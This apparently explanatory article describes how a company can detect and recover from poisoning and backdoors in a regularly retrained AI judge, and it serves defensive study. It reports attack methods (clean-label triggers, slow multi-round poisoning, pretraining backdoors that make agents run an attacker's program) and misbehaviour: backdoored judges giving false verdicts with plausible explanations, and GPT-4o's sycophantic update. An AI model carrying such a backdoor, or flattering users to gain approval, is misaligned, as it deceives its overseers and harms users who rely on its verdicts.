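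Training 51 small judges need not take much more compute than training one, since together they learn from the same pairs. Using them adds more compute than training them, because every verdict requires running all 51. Reinforcement learning also requires a numerical reward instead of a vote, so the company could use the median of the 51 rewards. If 14 models were corrupt, the median would still lie between the 12th and 40th lowest of the scores that the 51 models would have given without the corruption.

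Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that fewer groups can sometimes be enough. The usual guarantee assumes that one changed label can reverse a model's vote. If the operator can prove that reversing each of the 51 judges' votes would take at least 20 changed labels, reversing a 40 to 11 verdict would take at least 300. On CIFAR-10, ten groups with this extra information withstood up to 26.5% more label changes, at the median, than 1,000 groups without it. The main results cover only changed labels and extremely wide networks that researchers can analyse exactly, so they don't yet give an operator a usable guarantee for a language-model judge.

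### Partitioning for language models

*Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) describes the experiment closest to a test on a safety classifier. Its attack planted triggers in correctly labelled examples, which a label audit would miss, and needed 20% as much poisoned data as a baseline attack. A variant of partitioned training was the most effective defence compared, but the researchers warn that training the many models it requires may be impractical.

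*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended partitioning to models that write text. The models vote on each next token. In practical backdoor tests, this defence cut attack success from 40–48% to below 6%. In some experiments on preference data, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee that the first eight tokens of an answer would stay the same. By their measure, supervised fine-tuning was substantially more secure than direct preference optimisation. Running the models was slow. Retraining only part of each model reduced the delay but weakened the guarantees.

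Ghitu and Wicker's method also calculates how much poison an attacker would need to produce one particular output. This would suit a pointwise judge, because an attacker usually wants the top score. Suppose 41 of 51 judges give an answer 2 out of 5, eight give it 1 and two give it 5. An attacker would need to corrupt 17 groups to make the score 1, but 20 to make it 5. They tested models that write answers, not reward models or judges, so the drop in attack success they found may not carry over.

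### Comparing the new version with the old

After training, the company should give the March and April judges the same inputs, instructions and settings. Overall accuracy can hide most of what has changed. Suppose the March judge agrees with trusted labels on 1,600 of 2,000 test pairs and the April judge on 1,610. That gain of 10 could come from 60 corrected verdicts and 50 new errors, and the new errors could all concern one company's products.

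Only the 110 changed verdicts help show which judge is better. Even if the judges were equally good, a split of 60 to 50 or wider would be common, so this test doesn't establish that the April judge has improved. Reviewers should read all 110 without knowing which judge gave which verdict, then group those that changed from right to wrong by subject, source and shared words.

Some verdicts change for reasons unrelated to the retraining. A judge that writes explanations may give different answers when it runs twice, and a pairwise judge may favour whichever answer comes first. The company should therefore run the March judge twice and show each pair in both orders. If the March judge's own verdicts differ on 3% of pairs, much of a 5% difference between the March and April judges may be the same kind of variation.

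The company also needs separate tests for different purposes:

- **Cases that should stay the same.** These have trusted labels and cover the judge's ordinary work. A spoiled verdict here needs an explanation.
- **Cases that the update should change.** If the company is retraining the judge to handle a new tax law, it needs pairs about that law. Trusted people should label them, and the company should keep them out of training.
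- **Recent inputs without labels.** The company can run both judges on a large number of these and have people label only the pairs on which they disagree.

Mixing the tests together would hide failures. Suppose 40 of 2,000 test pairs concern the new law, and the April judge gets 20 of them wrong. Those errors lower overall accuracy by only one percentage point, but the judge does no better than chance on the new law, which is the subject of the update.

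A backdoor that both judges share causes no disagreement, so some pairs on which they agree should go to reviewers too.

### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

The poisoned reward models of Baumgärtner and colleagues passed ordinary accuracy tests, and a larger random test would not necessarily have exposed them. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, the probability that a random test of 10,000 contains none is

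$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

The company would need to sample about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one with the trigger. Even then, one wrong verdict would look like an ordinary mistake. If the attacker waits until the April judge is in use to send the trigger, no sample of earlier inputs will contain it.

Comparing the old and new judges makes a trigger easier to find when it is already in use. Suppose the company runs both judges on 100,000 recent inputs, ten of which contain the trigger. If their verdicts differ on 2% of ordinary inputs and on all ten triggered ones, reviewers get about 2,010 inputs to examine. The trigger appears in 0.5% of those, compared with 0.01% of the original set. Grouping the 2,010 inputs by shared words might then reveal it.

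The company can also look for triggers that nobody has used yet, because a word planted through the April data must appear in the April file. It could list every unusual word that occurs in at least 20 pairs, insert each into 20 prompts that the April judge normally gets right, and count how many verdicts change. With 3,000 words, this takes 60,000 comparisons. A trigger as effective as the one in Rando and Tramèr's smaller reward model with 0.5% poison would probably change at least eight of the 20 verdicts. A harmless word that changes 5% of verdicts on average would almost never change that many.

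The company should repeat the test with the words in the answers and run the March judge on the same inputs for comparison. The test would miss triggers based on writing style or sentence structure, and a cautious attacker could use a phrase made of common words.

### Searching the weights and reconstructing triggers

Some detection methods do not need the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020. TrojAI concentrated on finding backdoors in finished models, because many organisations use models that others have trained. The paper describes two main approaches.

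Weight analysis means checking a model's parameters for statistical oddities. It is fast and does not require running the model, but it works best on smaller models and when the operator has other models to compare them with. In large, complex models, the signs of a backdoor become too faint to detect. The company has only a few earlier judges for comparison, and one of them could contain the same backdoor.

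Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad behaviour to an input that causes it. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew, though it needs much more computing. For a reward model, the search could look for the text $t$ that most favours bad answers over good ones:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[r(x_i + t,\, y_i^{\text{bad}}) - r(x_i + t,\, y_i^{\text{good}})\right]$$

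Here $x_i + t$ is a test prompt with the text inserted, and it has two answers, one that people consider bad and one they consider good. A reward model should be easier to search than a chatbot, because it outputs a single number and the operator knows which answer should score higher. But the number of possible triggers grows quickly with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000 one-token triggers and 2.5 billion two-token ones. Practical methods use the model's gradients to choose promising candidates, and can miss the real trigger.

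A search may also find a trigger that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop these weaknesses by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers can exploit them too, so they are worth fixing, but they are not evidence of poisoning. Running the same search on the March judge would show whether the weakness is new.

If the company finds a planted trigger, it should remove the pairs responsible and retrain. The report describes completely removing a backdoor without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem, so repairing the weights directly could leave part of the backdoor behind. The report also calls securing large language models an unsolved challenge, because they accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. TrojAI's test rounds included image classifiers, text classifiers,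 reinforcement-learning agents and language models, but no round was specifically for reward models or judges.

### Detectors tested on a judge

Tong and colleagues tested detectors that looked for triggers in a poisoned judge's inputs or for signs of them in its verdicts. The table shows how often each detector flagged cases with and without a trigger, under full access.

| Detector | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure | Cases without a trigger |
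|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION: words that make a sentence less predictable | 93.75% | 81.25% | 78.75% | 81.25% to 82.5% |
| BKI: words that sharply change the judge's internal state | 0% | 0% | 52.5% | 20% |
| A larger model looking for explanations that don't match scores | 26.25% | 66.25% | 42.5% | 77.5% |

ONION caught nearly all the rare-word triggers but also flagged more than four in five clean cases, so its warnings would be almost useless. BKI did better than chance only when the trigger was a sentence structure. The larger model flagged clean cases more often than triggered ones, perhaps because the poisoned judge had learned to write explanations that fit its false scores. An operator should not treat a convincing explanation as evidence that the verdict has not been tampered with.

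### Auditing a model for hidden aims

An audit can also look for a general preference or hidden aim without knowing the trigger. Draganov and colleagues used three methods to audit chat models that had learned a hidden liking for Ronald Reagan from their poisoned data. In the first, an automated tool called Petri had one language model question the suspect model at length and another assess the conversation. In the second, they asked the model directly about its favourite thing and its loyalties. In the third, a prefill audit, they wrote the start of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let it continue. They took this last method from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Marks and colleagues.

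Direct questioning worked best. A GPT-5 judge concluded that something was wrong in every audit of the four poisoned models, compared with 30% of audits of an unpoisoned Gemma-3. The judge was much worse at identifying the problem, and its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of the audits of GPT-4.1, 30% of the audits of the poisoned Gemma-3, and none of the audits of the other two. Petri's scores for the poisoned models barely differed from its scores for the unpoisoned one.

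The audits did worse when the models had a backdoor that made them favour Catholicism after a mention of Reagan. Direct questioning raised suspicion in 20% of audits of GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 Mini and none for OLMo-2. The figure for Gemma-3 was still 80%, compared with 10% for its clean version, but no explanation mentioned Reagan or Catholicism, so an auditor would have suspected a problem without learning what it was.

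These percentages are rough. The clean Gemma-3 raised suspicion in 30% of audits in one series and 10% in the other. No other clean model was audited, so the figures for the other three models have no matching baseline. All the audited models were chat models. A reward model cannot answer questions about its loyalties, and a judge trained to give verdicts may answer them poorly.

The company can adapt the idea by inferring the judge's preferences from its verdicts. It could take 200 answers that recommend a product, make a copy of each that differs only in the brand name, and ask the judge to choose between each original and its copy. If the names are equally suitable, the judge should choose each about half the time. The company should run the same test on the March judge, because a brand's real reputation may explain some of the difference. Comparing the two judges' results can expose a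 general shift in preference on any subject the company thinks to test, but it would miss a triggered preference unless the test also included the trigger.

Examining the judge's internal states might reveal subjects that the company would not think of. Draganov and colleagues recommend research on this and cite 2026 work by Minder and colleagues, who found that changes in a model's internal activity after fine-tuning reveal information about narrow training subjects. A company updating a judge has both versions, so it could make this comparison. However, a month of preference data covers many subjects, and 212 poisoned pairs might leave too faint a trace to detect.

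The most direct evidence on reward models comes from *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, which trained a sparse-autoencoder classifier to detect known disturbances. The company could train a similar classifier by planting harmless triggers in test copies of its own judge. It would then have to test the classifier on other kinds of triggers, because a classifier that detects the planted triggers might still miss an attacker's.

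## Deciding whether to release an update, keep the old version or roll back

The company compares its April judge with March's, and in May it will compare May's with April's. Each update can look harmless even if the judge changes a great deal over a year. Suppose each monthly update changes 2% of the verdicts on a fixed set of 2,000 inputs, though real rates could be much higher or lower. Reviewers might accept those 40 changed verdicts without much discussion. But if each update changes a different 40, after 12 updates the judge will differ from the original on 480 verdicts, or 24%.

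The 24% is an upper limit, because later updates can reverse earlier changes. If the verdicts are yes or no and each update changes a random 2% of them, about 19% will differ from the original verdicts after a year. An attacker, or annotators who share a habit, would push every update in the same direction, so fewer of those changes would cancel out.

The company should therefore also compare each new version with a frozen reference, such as the judge it validated before the first of the 12 updates. Many of the 480 changed verdicts may be improvements, since the company retrains the judge to change some verdicts. If reviewers have confirmed 400 as improvements, they can examine the other 80 together. Six or seven unexplained changes a month would mean little, but 80 that nearly all favour one company's products would be a reason to stop.

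### Early attacks on retrained detectors

Security researchers studied this problem years before anyone trained a language model as a judge. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes attacks on SpamBayes, a filter that learns how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate email. The paper assumes an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on the email it receives. The attacker could send messages but not change their labels, so the filter was trained on them as spam.

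The attack messages contained tens of thousands of ordinary words, which the filter then associated with spam. When these messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate email. But the messages were so long that, at 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages together. An operator who counted words instead of messages would have noticed them.

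A second attack tried to make the filter block one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guessed 30% of the words in the email and sent 300 messages to an inbox of 5,000 messages. This changed how the filter classified 60% of the 20 emails the researchers targeted.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new message, then rejects the message if it makes the filter much worse at classifying 50 others. In a preliminary test, the defence caught every message from the first attack and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against the second attack because that attack targeted a future email that wasn't among the 50. Backdoored data would pass such a test for the same reason.

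In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied an attacker who spreads poisoned data over several rounds of retraining. The attacker's target was a detector that learned a network's normal traffic pattern and raised an alarm at unusual surges. The attacker added traffic to one route so that a later flood along it would look normal.

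Their longer study, *ANTIDOTE* (2009), compared fast and slow versions of this attack on a detector that the operator retrained every week. Without poison, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. It missed 28% after the attacker increased average traffic on the route by 10% in a single week, and 50% after an increase of about 18%. An attacker who increased traffic by 5% a week also reached 50%, after three weeks. Three weeks of 5% growth add up to nearly 16%, so the slow attacker added almost as much traffic as the fast one without a sudden change.

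The detector also screened its own training data, because the operator discarded any traffic it flagged. On the slower schedules, it rejected only about 5% of the attacker's traffic. When the traffic grew by 15% a week, it rejected more at first, but within about a month the poison had changed the detector so much that the rejection rate fell to the same level. A company that screens each month's pairs with the previous month's judge has the same weakness. It can avoid this by screening with a frozen reference, though the reference will become outdated.

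Rubinstein and colleagues tested the slow attack on simulated traffic with a stable weekly pattern, because the real six-month record varied too much for the detector to work consistently. They also built a detector based on medians, and poisoning affected it much less.

The poisoning experiments on reward models and judges described earlier put all the poison into a single round of training, so they don't show how well an attack spread over several rounds would work. In the closest result for language models, Williams and colleagues found that a chat model became more manipulative over several rounds of training on user votes, though no one was attacking it.

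### How the training window and contribution limits affect slow poisoning

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how far an attacker could move a simple detector that keeps learning. The detector finds the centre $c$ of its training points and flags any new point more than a distance $r$ from it. To get a distant point accepted, the attacker keeps sending points just inside the boundary in that direction.

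In one version, the detector gives each new point $x$ a fixed weight of $1/n$:

$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - c)$$

An attack point at distance $r$ moves the centre by $r/n$. If all the new points come from the attacker, the attacker needs $kn$ points to move the centre by $kr$. If the detector instead keeps all its data, each new point moves the centre less than the one before, and the attacker needs about $n(e^k - 1)$ points. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 3$, that is about 19,100 points instead of 3,000. Kloft and Laskov attribute the exponential result to a 2006 analysis by Nelson and Joseph, and note that a detector that never discards data is also slow to adjust to legitimate changes.

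Limiting the attacker's share of the data gives better protection, because honest points pull the centre back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the points, and the honest ones are centred on the original position and all accepted. When the centre has moved by a distance $d$, the average further movement per point is

$$\frac{\nu r - (1-\nu)d}{n}$$

This falls to zero at $d = r\nu/(1-\nu)$. An attacker with 5% of the data can therefore shift the average position of the centre by only about 5% of $r$, however long the attack continues. Kloft and Laskov prove that limits of this kind can strictly bound the attacker's gain, and their experiments on real web traffic agreed with their bounds.

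A judge is far more complicated than a single centre point, so these numbers do not apply to it. The reasoning is still useful for general shifts such as a preference for long answers, where honest labels counteract the attacker's every month. It supports limiting each contributor's share of the data, especially if the company trains only on recent pairs. It gives little reassurance about backdoors, because honest pairs seldom counteract them.

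### The chance of at least one compromised update

Suppose each update has a 2% chance of compromise and the updates are independent. Both are assumptions, since nobody has measured how often attackers compromise the retraining of supervisors. The chance of at least one compromise in 12 updates is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{12} \approx 0.215$$

or 21.5%. With four updates a year, it would be 7.8%, and with weekly updates 65%.

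These figures seem to support updating rarely, which helps more if the risk comes from the update itself, such as a compromised training program, than if it comes mainly from individual contributors. A quarterly update would still use the same pairs, collected over three months, so it may not reduce the risk from contributors much.

The updates are probably not independent either, because the same labelling firm and staff work on all of them. If one dishonest annotator stays all year, the risks in different months are correlated. Both a year with no compromise and a year with several bad updates are then more likely than the formula predicts.

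The harm also depends on how long a compromise lasts. If each update replaces everything the judge learned before, a compromise lasts one month, and the company can expect 0.24 compromised months a year. If a compromise persists until the end of the year, the company can expect 1.45 compromised months, about six times as many.

### Whether later clean training removes a backdoor

A backdoor will probably persist if the company keeps the poisoned pairs and trains on them again each month. If it deletes the pairs but continues training from the poisoned weights, the result is harder to predict. In the simplified reward model, pairs that lack the attacker's feature do not change the weight on that feature, so clean training would leave the preference in place unless a penalty on large weights gradually reduced that weight. Real networks don't follow this model exactly, and further fine-tuning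 on clean data mostly stopped the attack on one of Tong and colleagues' pointwise judges.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) showed that backdoors researchers had trained into language models could survive clean safety training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider's poison could survive from pretraining to a finished system. They trained models with 600 million to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poison. The backdoor was meant to make an AI agent, a model that runs commands on a computer, download and run the attacker's program.

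They then trained each model on clean data in three further stages: imitation of good examples, direct preference optimisation on safety comparisons, and reinforcement learning on computer tasks. After each stage, they ran each triggered prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if any response contained the malicious command. With the most effective poison and an ordinary folder name as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's attack success rates after the three stages were 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7%. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, they were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Clean training on safety preferences had almost no effect on either backdoor.

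The final rate depended on the size of the model and the form of the poison. With the folder name as trigger, it was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one. Documents that stated the attacker's rule as a fact worked much better than sample conversations that followed it, which gave a final rate of only 3.2% on the largest model. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and never produced the malicious command on a standard set of ordinary computer tasks.

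The poison came to roughly 500,000 documents, far more than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for a simpler backdoor. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the final rate was 1.4% in a single training run. Counting the best of 32 attempts also suits an attacker who can keep trying. A judge usually gives one verdict on each answer, so its single-attempt rate would matter more, and that rate can't be higher than the rate for 32 attempts.

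Hu and colleagues tested agents, and the poison entered during pretraining rather than through a monthly update. For a supervisor, the result is most relevant to the supplier of the starting weights. If those weights contain a backdoor, the company should not assume that a year of clean preference pairs will remove it. If the poison came from the company's own update set, the safer repair is to delete the suspect pairs and retrain from weights that predate them.

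### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, is a documented case of a harmful release that passed its tests. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily after OpenAI added ordinary user feedback to the rewards used in training. No attack was involved.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, during reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including work on memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

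An added reward signal can weaken a safeguard without altering it. Suppose the main reward model scores a flattering answer 0.4 points lower than a candid one, and user feedback scores it 0.6 points higher. If feedback makes up 30% of the total reward, the flattering answer scores 0.10 points lower overall. At 50%, it scores 0.10 points higher, and training starts to favour flattery. An operator who tested the main reward model by itself would find nothing wrong. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI's account does not give the real weights.

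OpenAI's automated tests before the release generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model gave positive feedback. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so it probably shared the weakness of the new training signal, since users who reward agreement during training are likely to reward it in a trial too.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Flattery was not on their list of things to check, and no release test measured it, although staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

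The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the updated model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter statement about the rollback, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

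OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, and it planned an optional early trial for some releases. It also said it would allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when other measurements looked good. A company retraining a judge could adopt the same rule by deciding in advance who may delay a release and what evidence they need.

A rough calculation can help set that standard. Suppose a week's delay would leave 100 wrong verdicts that the new judge would have corrected, while releasing a faulty judge would cause 10,000. If a week of investigation would find a real fault half the time, it would prevent 5,000 wrong verdicts on average when a fault exists, so waiting is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 2%. An experienced tester's doubt could easily justify an estimate above 2%, even if the tester can't explain it.

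### Choosing how to use the new version

The company does not have to choose between discarding the April judge and giving it all the work.

| Choice | The case for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the old judge | It still does well on the supervised model's current answers, and new data can't corrupt it | It becomes outdated and keeps any fault or backdoor it already has |
| Update rarely | The company has fewer releases to check and can audit each more thoroughly | Corrections arrive late, and each update changes more at once |
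| Run the new judge beside the old one | Reviewers can study its verdicts before they affect anything | Two judges cost more to run, and known errors continue |
| Use the new judge only for new cases | It corrects the known problem while leaving most verdicts unchanged | An attacker may be able to make an ordinary case look like a new one |
| Release it fully | The old judge is failing widely, and the new one has passed its audit and tests | Any fault that the tests missed affects every verdict |

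Suppose the company's judge gives 20,000 verdicts a day. If the April judge runs beside it and disagrees on 2% of them, reviewers have 400 cases a day to examine, or about 13 hours of work at two minutes each. They could review every case for a few days, then a random sample.

If the judge also trains a model, running both judges won't show whether that model would learn to exploit the April judge's mistakes, because only the March judge's scores affect training. The company can test for this by training a small temporary copy of the supervised model against the April judge and having people assess its answers. If the April judge's scores rise while people see no improvement, the company should not use the April judge for training.

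The company could send questions about the new tax law to the April judge and everything else to the March judge. This would limit the damage from a backdoor in the April judge, but only if the attacker could not choose the judge. If a program sends every prompt containing the words "tax law" to the April judge, an attacker can add those words to any prompt. The company could instead choose the judge from its own record of the task, and count how many cases go to each.

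If the supervisor is a safety classifier, the company can also run both versions and block any answer that either one flags as unsafe. If a backdoor planted in April made the new version pass a harmful answer, the pair would still block it as long as the March version flagged it. But if each version wrongly blocks 3% of safe answers, the pair could block up to 6% of them. The update also could not correct any of the March version's false alarms, because the pair would still block every answer the March version flagged.

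For a full release, the company can raise the new judge's share of the work in stages, for instance from 1% to 10% and then to 100%. This limits the harm from a widespread fault like GPT-4o's flattery, provided someone measures the right behaviour at each stage. But a staged release is a poor way to find a backdoor, because the trigger can be rare. At the 1% stage, the April judge would handle 200 of the 20,000 daily verdicts. If one input in 10,000 contained the trigger, the judge would receive one about every 50 days.

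Whichever option it chooses, the company should keep the old judge ready to run, along with its instructions, settings and software. It should also practise switching back before an emergency, since the switch took even OpenAI about a day.

### What to do after finding poison

The first step is to stop using the poisoned judge for verdicts and for training. If the company only switches the live service back, a background training run may still be using the bad scores. While engineers restore an older version, people can make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

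Going back one version may not remove the fault. If an annotator added 20 bad pairs a month for a year, several earlier judges could have it too. Once the company knows the trigger, it can test every stored version and restore the latest one the trigger doesn't affect, preferably one trained before the first known bad pair. But an older judge lacks later corrections. If the company has to return to a version trained without data on the new tax law, people should judge cases involving that law until a replacement is ready.

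The company should also suspend the suspect's access and preserve the poisoned pairs, weights and logs. Deleting them immediately would make it harder to find accomplices.

Next, the company traces the known bad pairs through its signed records, which should show who supplied them and which judges trained on them. If the records don't identify who was responsible, the company can retrain test copies of the judge without some contributors' data and see whether the trigger still works. This resembles the defence that Nelson and colleagues tested, except that the company now has the attacker's target in its test set. If one of the 60 annotators planted the whole backdoor, repeatedly halving the group of suspects would identify that person in about six rounds. The search is less reliable if several annotators worked together, because both halves of the group, or neither, might contain enough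 poison to produce the backdoor.

The company must also recheck the verdicts the poisoned judge has given. At 20,000 a day, a judge in use for 30 days has given 600,000. The company can first search their inputs for the trigger, which would find only 60 cases if it appears in one input in 10,000. But the attacker may have used variations of the trigger, so the restored judge should also rescore all 600,000. If the two judges disagree on 2%, reviewers have 12,000 cases to check, about 400 hours of work at two minutes each. They should start with verdicts that approved a model for release or passed possibly unsafe content.

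Finally, the company has to examine every model trained on the corrupted scores, because restoring the judge does not change what those models have learned. The company may have used the April judge to train its chatbot and label pairs for the May judge, and another team may have trained a model on the April judge's scores. Each of these models may have produced training data for others, so the company has to check those models too, along with any trained on their output in turn. It also needs to warn customers and partners who trained on the scores.

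Some of these models may be unaffected, since Rando and Tramèr needed far more poisoned data to backdoor their chat model than to corrupt its reward model. To check, the company can put the trigger in 300 varied prompts and compare the chatbot's answers with those of a version that never trained against the April judge. If none of the 300 answers shows the bad behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Hu and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on later clean training to remove whatever remains. If the chatbot does important work, it is safer to return to the version from before it was trained on the April judge's scores and repeat the training with a clean judge.

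The company has to decide separately what to keep from the May update set. It should remove the labels that the April judge supplied. Labels from people may still be correct even if an affected chatbot wrote the answers, so the company can keep those pairs after auditing them for the trigger and the behaviour it caused. The replacement judge then has to pass the same audit and tests as any other update, with the attacker's trigger and close variations added to the permanent test set.
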